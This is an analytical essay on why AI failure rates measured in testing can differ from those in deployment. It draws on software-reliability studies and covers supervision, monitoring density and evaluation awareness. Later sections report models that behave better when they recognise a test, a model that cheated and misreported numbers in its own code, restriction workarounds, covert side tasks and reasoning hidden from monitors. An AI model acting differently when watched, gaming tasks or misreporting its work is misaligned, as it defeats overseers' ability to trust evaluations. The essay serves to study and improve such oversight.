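A developer can favour inputs that are likely to cause failures and still estimate the failure rate, as long as they know the probability of choosing each input. An input that was five times as likely to be chosen as another counts for a fifth as much in the estimate. Adversarial testers can't estimate the failure rate this way, because they don't know how likely they were to invent each prompt.

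Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, tested this idea on DistilBERT, a small language model that they used only to label reviews as positive or negative. The model gives a probability with each label, so the researchers could find the least certain labels before anyone checked them. They compared seven ways of choosing which reviews to check, on three datasets, and repeated each experiment 30 times.

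DistilBERT mislabels about 11% of a set of 50,000 film reviews. When 200 of these reviews were chosen at random as tests, they revealed about 22 failures on average. DeepEST, a method that adapts its choices to favour likely failures, found about 76. Random sampling was still among the most accurate methods for estimating the overall failure rate, and DeepEST was only slightly less accurate. Another method, which divided the reviews into groups, found about 79 failures but gave much worse estimates. The main benefit of adaptive testing here was therefore that it found more failures to learn from.

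One method could choose the same review more than once. It found an average of 350 failures in a dataset where the model gets only about 141 reviews wrong, so its count must include repeats.

It's hard to know how well this would work for a chatbot, because a long answer has no single confidence score and whether it is a failure may be a matter of judgement. The method also has trouble with errors that the model makes confidently. The sampler rarely picks them and gives each one a large weight, so finding one more or one fewer can change the estimate considerably. A test of a few hundred inputs can find many failures when the failure rate is 11%, but if a model fails once in 100,000 uses, the test will probably find none unless the sampler is extremely good at predicting them.

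### Whether anyone can list the uses of an assistant

The most serious objection to using operational profiles for language models is that nobody designed the set of things people ask a general-purpose assistant to do, so nobody could list them all. Musa's engineers could list 11 operations for Fone Follower because they had designed them all.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues reply that engineers have always started with rough profiles and improved them with logs and usage data. They cite a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT as one source of such data. HIP-LLM keeps test results separate from the profile's weights, so a developer can update the profile without changing the reliability model.

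This answers much of the objection, because a developer can sort a sample of real conversations into classes and count them without foreseeing every request. In 100,000 conversations, a class that makes up 0.1% of use would appear about 100 times, enough to estimate its share to within about 20%. A use that occurs once in a million conversations probably wouldn't appear in that sample at all. Musa could include hardware recovery at that frequency because engineers knew it existed and could estimate how often it would happen without waiting for it.

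Sorting the conversations is harder than counting them. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 1% of everyday conversations as high-stakes. In the three-class example, the high-stakes share would then appear to be 1% instead of 0.1%, because everyday conversations are so much more common. If the developer applied the 5% failure rate to every conversation labeled high-stakes, the estimated overall rate would rise from 0.0635% to about 0.108%.

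Researchers have disagreed about how much such errors matter. In *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs. testing accuracy* (1996), Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella studied a program whose faults they already knew and found that errors in the profile had little effect on the predictions of reliability growth models. In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego used randomly generated models of programs and found that errors in the reliability estimates grew nonlinearly with errors in the profile.

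The effect probably depends on which shares are wrong. In the three-class example, doubling the high-stakes share to 0.2% raises the overall failure rate by 8%, while increasing the specialised share from 9.9% to 15% raises it by 39%. A developer can repeat this calculation with several plausible profiles and report the range of results.

A single overall profile may also fail to describe any customer well. A hospital and a software company, for example, might use the same model with different instructions and tools. In *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, Juhlin (1992) dealt with varied customers at AT&T by splitting the profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile. This reduced the variation to a set of environments that testers could build. For a language model, the configuration would include the system prompt and the tools, and the usage would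 be the requests people make in that setting.

A developer with access to real conversations can also skip the list and draw test inputs directly from them, which is the idea behind replaying real traffic. A new product has no traffic yet, so its developer has to borrow the profile of an earlier version or a similar system. The borrowed profile will miss any later changes in what users do, as well as uses that the new product makes possible for the first time.

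## What field records show about software after release

Long before AI systems had a billion users, companies such as IBM and Microsoft collected reports of failures in software that ran on thousands or millions of machines. These field records show what testing missed, but they also have large gaps.

### Faults that cause a failure once in 5,000 years

In a 1984 paper in IBM's research journal, Adams analyzed how often individual software faults cause problems in use. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in his data on large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

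Testers running ten machines for a year would have a 0.2% chance of triggering a particular fault of this kind. But if 100,000 customers ran the program continuously, the fault would cause about 20 failures a year. A program with 100 such faults would cause about 2,000 failures a year among those customers, even though each customer would wait 50 years on average to see one.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model. If a conversation lasts a minute, a failure that happens once in 5,000 years of execution would happen about once in 2.6 billion conversations. At a billion conversations a day, that is once every two or three days.

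Adams also found that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures. Most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance therefore came from fixing a few faults that caused frequent failures, which customers tended to discover early. Fixes can contain mistakes too, so once a program had been in use for hundreds of months, Adams thought the typical customer should leave most newly found faults alone until they caused a problem.

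### Diminishing returns from fixing faults

Reliability growth models, such as Musa and Ackerman's curve, estimate how reliable a program has become as engineers fix it. Littlewood and Strigini applied another one to test data from a command and control system, with these results (both times are in the same units of execution time):

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
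|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 |

Total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Each extra unit of mean time to failure took about 66 units of testing between the 40th and 70th failures, and about 116 between the 100th and 130th.

Testing tends to find the faults that cause failures most often first. Suppose a program has one fault that causes a failure in 1 of 100 uses and another that causes one in 1 of 100,000. Testers will find the first after about 100 uses, and fixing it cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 1,000. They then need about 100,000 uses to find the second, and fixing it lowers the failure rate by only 0.001 percentage points.

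One conservative growth model needs only the number of faults at release, N, and the operating time since then, T. A fault with failure rate λ has a chance exp(−λT) of causing no failure during that time, so its expected contribution to the remaining failure rate is λ × exp(−λT). This is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. All N faults together can therefore contribute at most

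N / (eT)

With 100 faults and 1,000 hours of operation, the bound is one failure every 27 hours. Improving it to one every 270 hours takes 10,000 hours of operation. The bound assumes that engineers remove each fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini think engineers can often get accurate predictions for modest reliability targets by comparing several models' earlier forecasts with what then happened. But the predictions apply only to conditions like those of the test. An operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into one for another.

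Butler and Finelli worked out how far a growth model would have to extrapolate to reach aviation's requirements. Their data came from *Software reliability*, in which Nagel and Skrivan ran programs repeatedly to measure the failure rate of each successive version. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted line, the failure rate falls by a factor of about four with each fix. If the program takes ten inputs a second and its probability of failure in a 10-hour mission can be no higher than 10⁻⁹, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

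For the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time needed to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates aren't reliable forecasts, because a line through six points can't be used to predict how the seventeenth fix after them will turn out. But even if the model held perfectly throughout, that much testing would be impossible.

### Whether faults found in testing predict later ones

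In *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) studied two releases of a telephone switching system to test whether the parts of a program with many faults in testing also cause trouble after release. They took a random sample of new or modified modules (the separate units that make up a program), 140 from one release and 246 from the other, with 5,315 faults in all. They counted faults from function and system tests as pre-release, and those from tests at customers' sites and the first year of operation as post-release.

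In the first release, 93% of the faults found before release were in modules that had no faults afterwards, and in the second, 77% were. In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) called this result "especially devastating" for much of the research on predicting software quality. They concluded that a module with many faults per line before release was likely to have few afterwards, and vice versa.

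Two replications reached the opposite conclusion. Andersson and Runeson (2007), in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, studied three telecommunications projects with about 8,000 faults. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, studied five releases of an Ericsson mobile switching product with about 18,500 faults. In each of these eight cases, modules without later faults had contained only 2% to 36% of the pre-release faults.

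The gap between 93% and 2% looks enormous, but much of it comes from how many modules had no later faults at all. In Fenton and Ohlsson's first release, those modules made up 88% of the code, so they would have contained most of the pre-release faults even if there were no connection between earlier and later faults. Galinac Grbac and colleagues give the figures needed to make the same comparison for both replications:

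| Study | Share of code in modules with no later faults | Share of pre-release faults in those modules |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson, first release | 88% | 93% |
| Andersson and Runeson, three projects | 68%, 59%, 30% | 36%, 29%, 13% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues, five releases | 50%, 12%, 8%, 50%, 12% | 26%, 10%, 3%, 25%, 2% |

If faults found before and after release were unrelated, and faults were spread evenly through the code, the two columns would be about equal. They are nearly equal for Fenton and Ohlsson's first release, which therefore shows little relationship rather than a strong inverse one. In both replications, the modules without later faults had a smaller share of the pre-release faults than of the code, often about half as large. Faults found in testing therefore predicted later ones in the replications, but far from perfectly.

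The studies also define "post-release" differently. Andersson and Runeson counted faults from site tests and the first months of operation. Galinac Grbac and colleagues had data only from site tests, which take place before the product goes into operation. They argue that later faults could only lower their percentages and so strengthen the result. They are right about the percentages, but later faults would also reduce the share of code in modules with no post-release faults, so the relationship might not look stronger.

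Uneven testing could explain much of the disagreement. Fenton and Neil suggest that the modules with few pre-release faults may not have been properly tested, while testers may have found and removed nearly all the faults in the others. Fenton and Ohlsson had no data on test effort. Galinac Grbac and colleagues describe another study, in which Wu and colleagues found that modules that had seemed good in testing accounted for 94.4% of one project's faults in the field. The same developers' next project used the same languages and tools but didn't show this pattern. Wu and colleagues traced the difference to how much review and testing each project received.

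Uneven use also matters, because a module that nobody uses can't produce a failure report, however faulty it is. Andersson and Runeson instead attributed their own result to some modules being central to the design and remaining prone to faults throughout their lives. None of the three studies measured both effort and use, so they can't show how much each factor contributes.

AI developers face the same problem when they compare areas of testing. If red-teamers find 40 failures in medical advice and five in legal advice, the model may be worse at medical advice, or the testers may have spent eight times as long on it. Recording the hours spent and the number of prompts tried would help tell these explanations apart. Many failures in testing are also a worse sign for a language model than for an ordinary program, because finding a failure doesn't necessarily lead to fixing its cause.

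### How the causes of failure change over time

A fault can lie dormant for years until the right conditions occur. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, call these conditions *triggers*. They studied an IBM operating system product with several million lines of code for two years after release, and read the reports on 2,770 faults to classify each one by its trigger. They then matched each trigger to the kind of check that should have caught the fault.

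Only 720 of the faults, about 26%, had triggers that belong to system testing, such as heavy workloads and unusual hardware. Design reviews, code inspections or tests of individual functions should have caught the others earlier. Chillarege and Bassin point out that many developers hope only the last stage of testing misses faults.

The mix of failures changed as customers used the product in new ways. Problems starting the system, errors in the documentation and older applications that no longer worked came up very early. Failures to work with other products of the same generation peaked almost a year later, probably because customers had begun installing products that didn't exist when IBM tested this one. Failures under heavy load didn't appear until the second year, and failures caused by hardware changes were most likely to occur well into that year. Customers also seem to have become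 more adventurous, since faults that a single simple command could trigger were more common in the first year and faults that took unusual combinations of settings in the second.

These counts come from one product and aren't adjusted for the number of customers, which grew quickly after release. But growth alone can't explain why the triggers peaked in different months, because it would have affected them all at about the same time. A few weeks' trial of an AI agent could similarly miss late triggers, such as customers connecting the agent to new tools a year later.

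Some failures become less common without any repair. In Jalote and Murphy (2004), in *Reliability Growth in Software Products*, customers of one programming product reported about 0.08 failures per copy in the first month and 0.013 in the eleventh, although the developer had released no new version. Jalote and Murphy attribute such declines to users learning to avoid what goes wrong and setting up their computers properly. In their model, a copy that a customer has owned for i months has the failure rate

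λ(i) = λ₀ × αⁱ + λ_f

where λ₀ is the extra failure rate at the start, α is the fraction of it that remains after each month and λ_f is the rate that users eventually settle at. For this product, α was 0.4 and λ_f was 0.008 failures a month, about a sixth of the average rate across all customers in the second month.

The model assumes that customers always report the same share of failures. Some of the apparent improvement could come from customers who stop reporting a problem once they know a workaround. Sales raised the number of reports from 367 in the first month to 1,058 in the eleventh, so the developer's workload didn't fall.

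### Why field records undercount failures

The usual estimate of a failure rate in the field is

λ = F / (N × T)

where F is the number of failures, N is the number of installed copies and T is the length of the period. Jalote, Murphy and colleagues (2004), in *Measuring Reliability of Software Products*, explain why a company that sells to the mass market may know only T.

Developers never hear about many failures because users often solve the problem themselves, or take it to a shop or their employer's support staff. Jalote and Murphy cite one analysis based on the assumption that customers report just 10% of failures. The number of copies in use is also uncertain, because some sit unsold with distributors and a large organisation may install any number under one licence. The measured period usually includes every hour of the day, although most people use a program for only part of the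 day.

These errors multiply. If customers report 10% of failures and use the program for two hours a day instead of 24, the true failure rate per hour of use is 120 times the estimate. If also only half of the copies sold are in use, it is 240 times. Unlimited licences have the opposite effect and push the estimate up, because more copies are in use than the developer knows about.

Removing duplicate reports, as Galinac Grbac and colleagues did in order to count faults, hides how many failures each fault caused. If 990 of 1,000 reports come from one fault and the other 10 from two more, removing the duplicates leaves three records and no sign that one fault matters far more than the others. *Measurement of failure rate in widely distributed software* (Chillarege, Biyani and Rosenthal, 1995) therefore recorded each fault's "weight", the number of failures it caused, and its "window", the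 time between the first and the last. More severe faults had larger weights and longer windows. The average time between failures was about four years for one release of the product and two years for the next. Even with a four-year average, 200,000 customers would together have about 137 failures a day.

Automatic logging can fill many of the gaps. For Office 2003, Microsoft recorded crashes, freezes and minutes of active use from hundreds of thousands of volunteers, which gave it F, N and actual usage for that group. Jalote and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers aren't a random sample. The log also misses failures that the program can't recognise.

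A company that hosts its own AI model can count conversations exactly, which removes most of the uncertainty about how much the model is used (a company that lets people download its model can't do this). Its count of failures is likely to be less reliable than a count of software crashes. Crashes are obvious, but a person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may not recognise a wrong answer, and then neither the user nor an automatic log will report it. A fall in complaints could therefore mean that the model makes fewer mistakes or that its mistakes have become more convincing.

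Beta releases, which are test versions given to volunteers, can provide field data before general release. Mullally, Ni and colleagues (2011) used data from several releases of a large commercial operating system, covering more than three million users, to predict reliability after release. They adjusted the beta results for differences in how people used the software and reported that their predictions were accurate. They considered it impractical for a company to imitate the habits of millions of users in its own tests.

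### When developers can't remove faults one by one

In a growth model, a failure leads an engineer to a fault, and the fix removes it without disturbing much else. Retraining a language model is less precise, and a fault can remain even after it has caused many failures, so the N/(eT) bound doesn't apply. A falling failure rate over several versions is also weaker evidence that the rate will keep falling, since each retraining can introduce new faults.

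Adams's point about priorities is still useful. If a few kinds of failure do most of the harm, a developer can start with filters or system prompts for those. This works less well for the many rare kinds, because building a filter for each would take a lot of work and could also block acceptable answers.

An AI company that hosts its model can deliver a fix to every user at once, whereas Jalote and Murphy cite informal estimates that fewer than 1% of users downloaded patches. But a bad change also reaches everyone at once, while Adams's customers could wait to install a fix until they needed it. Before replacing a model, the developer should therefore repeat the tests for old failures as well as new ones, including failures that seemed fixed in an earlier version.

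## How thinner oversight changes what a test result predicts

Customers in Jalote and Murphy's study reported fewer and fewer failures from a program that never changed. When an AI system moves from a supervised trial to large-scale use, harm can rise even though the model hasn't changed either. The correction rate c falls, so failures that a supervisor would have stopped now do harm. The oversight density d also falls, so failures that a reviewer would have spotted go unrecorded. The failure rate p may rise too, because the model may behave worse in ordinary use than in anything it recognises as a test. A good test result doesn't rule out any of these changes.

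### Failures that nobody corrects

A supervised trial measures the system together with its supervisors. The average number of harmful failures per use is p(1 − c), so if p is the same before and after release, it cancels out of the comparison:

harm per use after release ÷ harm per use in the trial = (1 − c after release) ÷ (1 − c in the trial)

Suppose supervisors correct 90% of failures in the trial and users correct 5% after release. The share of failures left uncorrected rises from 10% to 95%, so harm per use is 9.5 times as high. With a failure rate of 1%, a trial of 10,000 uses would contain about 100 failures, of which about ten would do harm. A developer who scaled up those ten would expect 10,000 harmful failures in 10 million uses, but there would be about 95,000.

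| Corrected in the trial | Corrected after release | Rise in harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 5% | 9.5 times |
| 99% | 5% | 95 times |
| 99% | 90% | 10 times |

The better the supervisors are, the more the trial's harm count understates the harm that would occur without them. The last row is easy to overlook because correcting 90% of failures still sounds like good supervision.

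The share of failures corrected, c, can also fall because use grows and the staff doesn't. Suppose a team can check 5,000 outputs a day before they go out, and corrects 90% of the failures among them. If use grows from 5,000 outputs a day to 50,000, c falls from 0.9 to 0.09. Ten times as much use then causes 91 times as many harmful failures a day.

The team could read faster, but a quick reader can miss an error that comes with a plausible explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on a new benchmark of tasks that tempt a model to cheat. When an automatic grader flagged some attempts as cheating, peralice skimmed them, found the model's account of its work convincing and suspected bugs in the grader. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, which hid what the code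 was doing. We can't estimate from one anecdote what share of errors people miss. But this reader was an expert looking at attempts that a grader had already flagged, and most users get no such warning.

Supervisors also affect which failures look important. Suppose 0.9% of uses produce an obvious failure and 0.1% produce a subtle one, and supervisors correct 99% of the obvious failures but only 10% of the subtle ones. About nine-tenths of the harm in the trial then comes from subtle failures. If users correct 5% of each kind after release, nine-tenths of the harm comes from obvious failures, so a developer who used the trial's harm records to decide what to fix would have prioritized the wrong kind.

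For an AI agent, even the failure rate p may depend on supervision, because one uncorrected mistake can lead to others. Suppose every two uncorrected failures cause one more on average. When the share of failures corrected, c, falls from 0.9 to 0.05, harm rises about 17-fold instead of 9.5-fold, because supervisors had also been preventing these further failures.

The developer can avoid much of this by recording every failure in the trial, including the ones that supervisors corrected. The developer can then estimate p and c separately and recalculate the expected harm with a lower c. This doesn't work if supervisors fix mistakes without reporting them. In the first example, the developer would then know about only ten of the 100 failures, and would estimate the failure rate at 0.1% instead of 1%.

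### Failures that nobody records

After release, the recorded failure rate is p × d, the true rate multiplied by the oversight density. If the recorded rate falls, either the system has improved or the checking has got worse. In this example, the system gets worse while the reports suggest the opposite:

| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| True failure rate (p) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
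| Share read | 2% | 0.2% |
| Failures recognised when read | 75% | 50% |
| Oversight density (d) | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| Actual failures | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Recorded failures | 150 | 40 |

Failures quadruple, but reports of them fall by almost three-quarters. Dividing reports by the number of conversations read, instead of by all conversations, would reveal a problem, because that rate rises from 0.075% to 0.1%. The rate still does not reflect most of the increase in failures, because reviewers have also become worse at recognising them.

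Recorded failures can also rise when the model has not changed. If the company installed a monitor in the seventh month that raised d from 0.001 to 0.3, the count would rise 300-fold. Anyone who judged the company by its published failure counts would then penalise it for improving its checks.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the model worked around restrictions in under 0.01% of "monitored completions" in internal use. This rate includes only the cases that the monitoring recognised. If it recognised only one in ten, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, a task of 200 independent completions would have about an 18% chance of including at least one case, compared with 2% at a rate of 0.01%. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks without detection, which it regards as weak evidence that the model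 may be harder to monitor.

So d can fall even when software examines every output. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, their paper on OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out that finding deception often depends on a model revealing its intentions in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They think this generally works today, but that future models may write reasoning that is harder to follow, skip important steps or learn to hide their intent. A grader that worked well on one model could then miss more failures in the next, and the recorded failure rate would drop.

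Comparing test results with real use may not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues use the same graders before and after release, which makes the two failure rates comparable. But a grader that missed half of some kind of failure would halve both measured rates for it, so a forecast based on the test rate would still seem to match the rate in real use.

### Whether models recognise tests

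Recognising a test and acting differently because of it are separate steps, and the evidence for recognition is much stronger.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests, using conversations and tasks it had already completed. These came from real ChatGPT traffic and from conventional tests, including coding tasks, mathematics problems and alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as scheming and cheating. The researchers gave each full transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the transcript came from a test or from real use. They also used other monitors to check the original model's chain of thought, one for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test and another for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process.

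| What the researchers measured | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classes the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model reasons about the oversight process | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

Reasoning about oversight was at least seven times as common in each group of tests as in real use, and over 500 times as common in alignment tests. The real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

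The detector's result shows what GPT-5.2 can work out when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that asking a model doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while answering the original prompt. The chain of thought is more direct evidence of that, but only if the model writes the thought down.

Models may represent the difference without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in the internal activations of six models with downloadable weights. They used 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", to find a direction in the activations that separates the two. They then checked whether the same direction separates real chats from the questions in an honesty benchmark. Given one of each, it would rank them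 correctly more than 70% of the time at the best layer of every model. (Random guessing would get 50%.)

At least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty questions gave no sign that the model thought it was in a test, and the internal measure barely predicted which responses would show such a sign. But when the researchers pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side, three of the four models they tried this on talked more about being tested. The internal difference can therefore influence what a model writes.

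The measure may partly reflect differences in style and subject between benchmark questions and real chats, so these results don't prove that the models had concluded they were in a test. But the results do mean that if a model doesn't mention being tested, that is poor evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. Anthropic says on its Alignment Science blog that it chose its main audit case studies from transcripts in which the model never mentioned being tested, and acknowledges that this precaution is far from enough.

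A fall in stated awareness of being tested is hard to interpret for the same reason. In real ChatGPT traffic, one of OpenAI's graders flagged such statements in 10.3 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2, but only 2.2 from GPT-5.4. The newer model may have suspected tests less often or mentioned its suspicions less often.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Models that mention being tested tend to behave more safely. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies linking such statements to more refusals and inflated safety scores. But an odd, obviously harmful request could easily lead a model both to suspect a test and to refuse, without the suspicion causing the refusal. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the request the same.

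Telling a model that it is being tested can change how often it cheats, but the effect can differ greatly between two successive models. peralice took a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of attempts with cheating fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covered a single task, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests.

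Researchers can also edit the model's chain of thought. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested.

Researchers can also *steer* a model, which means changing its activations while it runs. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Alignment training had strengthened several internal features, including one associated with fake or suspicious content. When Anthropic suppressed that feature, the model mentioned being tested much less and misbehaved more, so its results moved closer to those of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the newer model's apparent improvement may therefore have depended on recognising tests.

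Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 were weaker. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's report that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic suggests the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than its tests imply. But wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. thezvi thinks it shouldn't be very hard to find out which explanation is right.

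Heidari and colleagues found that steering a model's activations too far can damage its output, and one model sometimes returned nothing. If a steered model misbehaves more, researchers therefore need to check that steering hasn't just made it worse at everything.

Researchers can check the method on a model whose reaction to tests they already know. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes how researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a program expects) to its Python code in tests but not in real use. Steering it towards "real use" made it add them less often, as it should if the method works. But a habit that researchers deliberately trained may be easier to find and switch off than one that emerges by itself.

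Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if nothing real seems to be at stake. In that case, a test would overstate how often the model fails in use. The type of test the model believes it is in also seems to matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. Suppressing all thoughts about testing could therefore hide two opposite effects.

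Models that are better at detecting tests do not necessarily react more to them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of awareness across open models and found that only one of 15 correlations between them was significant. Measuring how well a model recognizes tests therefore does not replace measuring what it does.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a recent audit in which Anthropic tried to measure together whether a model recognized that it was being tested and whether this affected its decisions. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a particular choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5,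 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

The 43% can't be converted into a failure rate without that information. If awareness prevented every failure in those transcripts, had no effect on the others and was unrelated to how likely each situation was to prompt misbehavior, the failure rate without awareness would be about 1.75 times the audit's figure. But suspicion may be most common in the situations most likely to prompt misbehavior, in which case the gap could be much larger. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

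### How recognition and reaction combine

A simple calculation shows why both steps matter. Let q be the share of test conversations in which the model thinks it is in a test, and r the same share in real use. If its failure rate is A when it thinks so and B when it doesn't, then

failure rate in the test = qA + (1 − q)B

failure rate in use = rA + (1 − r)B

For illustration, take q = 98.9% and r = 5.38% from OpenAI's detector, and use peralice's cheating rates for A and B. With Fable 5.2's rates of 7% and 34%, the failure rate would be 7.3% in the test and 32.5% in use, about 4.5 times as high. With Fable 5.1's rates of 53% and 57%, the failure rate in use would be only about 1.07 times the test rate. Both calculations assume the same ability to recognise tests, so the difference between the models comes entirely from how they react when they recognise one.

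This calculation combines measurements of different models, and it assumes that a model that can identify a test when asked also does so while working. The two Fable models may have different failure rates outside peralice's task. If the assumptions held and a model never failed when it recognised a test, its true failure rate could be about 86 times its rate in the test. If it also recognised every test, it would pass any number of them.

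### What better test sampling can remove

A larger test makes the estimate more precise but removes none of these effects. Drawing test inputs from real conversations is more useful, because it can make a test much harder for the model to recognise. Williams and colleagues use this method mainly to forecast failure rates, but it also removed most of the difference in recognition between testing and real use. When they had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, all three measures of its awareness of being tested were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

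Models may still sometimes recognize a realistic test. Williams and colleagues warn that even subtle mismatches between a test and the real environment can make a model aware that it is being tested, and a later model may notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed. A developer can therefore run the same tasks with and without a statement that they are tests, as peralice did. If the failure rate hardly changes, recognition is less of a concern, at least on those tasks. But the comparison could understate the effect of recognition if the model already suspected a test without the statement.

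Correction depends on the people and software around the model, so changing the test inputs cannot restore it once it is lost. To estimate c, a developer has to study those people and that software directly, for example by planting harmless mistakes in an agent's work and counting how many its users stop in time.

Lost visibility also remains a problem, because it depends on what happens to outputs after release. If the developer reviews a random sample and records its size, it can avoid mistaking a drop in the number of outputs read for a drop in failures. It still has to check the reviewers or graders separately to find out how many failures they miss in the outputs they read.

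The three effects can also combine. Suppose the failure rate in use is twice the rate in the test, c falls from 0.9 to 0.05, and d falls from 0.9 to 0.001. Harm per use would then be 19 times as high as in the test, while the recorded failure rate would be 1/450 of the rate in the test.

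## When real inputs and conditions differ from the test

An AI system can fail more often after release because people use it differently from the testers. This can happen even if its supervisors are as careful as before and it never detects that it is being tested. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system was tested on and the inputs it receives in use.

Sometimes the system gets more of the requests it handles badly, and a developer can use old test results to account for that. At other times it gets worse at a familiar kind of request because the setting has changed, and only new tests will help. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, which developers evaluate for particular roads, weather and traffic. Developers need more evidence to extend a good result to other conditions.

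### When the mix of uses changes

Suppose users of the assistant in the three-class example find that it handles everyday requests well and start bringing it more specialised work and more important decisions.

| Kind of use | Failure rate | Share at release | Share later | Contribution at release | Contribution later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.01% | 90% | 69% | 0.0090% | 0.0069% |
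| Specialised | 0.5% | 9.9% | 30% | 0.0495% | 0.1500% |
| High-stakes | 5% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.0050% | 0.0500% |
| All | | 100% | 100% | 0.0635% | 0.207% |

The same model now fails more than three times as often, producing about 20,700 failures in 10 million uses instead of 6,350. If each high-stakes failure does 100 times as much harm as any other, total harm rises about ninefold.

In this example, the shift happened because the system worked well. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists such changes in users' behaviour among the limits of testing before release, along with unintended uses and data that change over time. Users can also adapt in ways that reduce failures, as Jalote and Murphy's customers did.

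A test conducted only in English can miss failures that occur when users ask the same questions in another language. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of seven AI platforms by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. When researchers asked in Spanish about voting, 32% of the responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

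### Reweighting old test results

If the mix changes but the failure rate within each class doesn't, the developer can reuse the old results by giving each one a weight:

weight = probability of that kind of input in use ÷ its probability in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the total number of tests. Each class has 1,000 tests, so it makes up a third of the total. For the original mix, an everyday result has a weight of 0.9 ÷ ⅓ = 2.7, a specialised result 0.297 and a high-stakes result 0.003. For the later mix, the weights are 2.07, 0.9 and 0.03.

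Unequal weights make some results count for very little. The *effective sample size* estimates how many equally weighted tests would carry the same information:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

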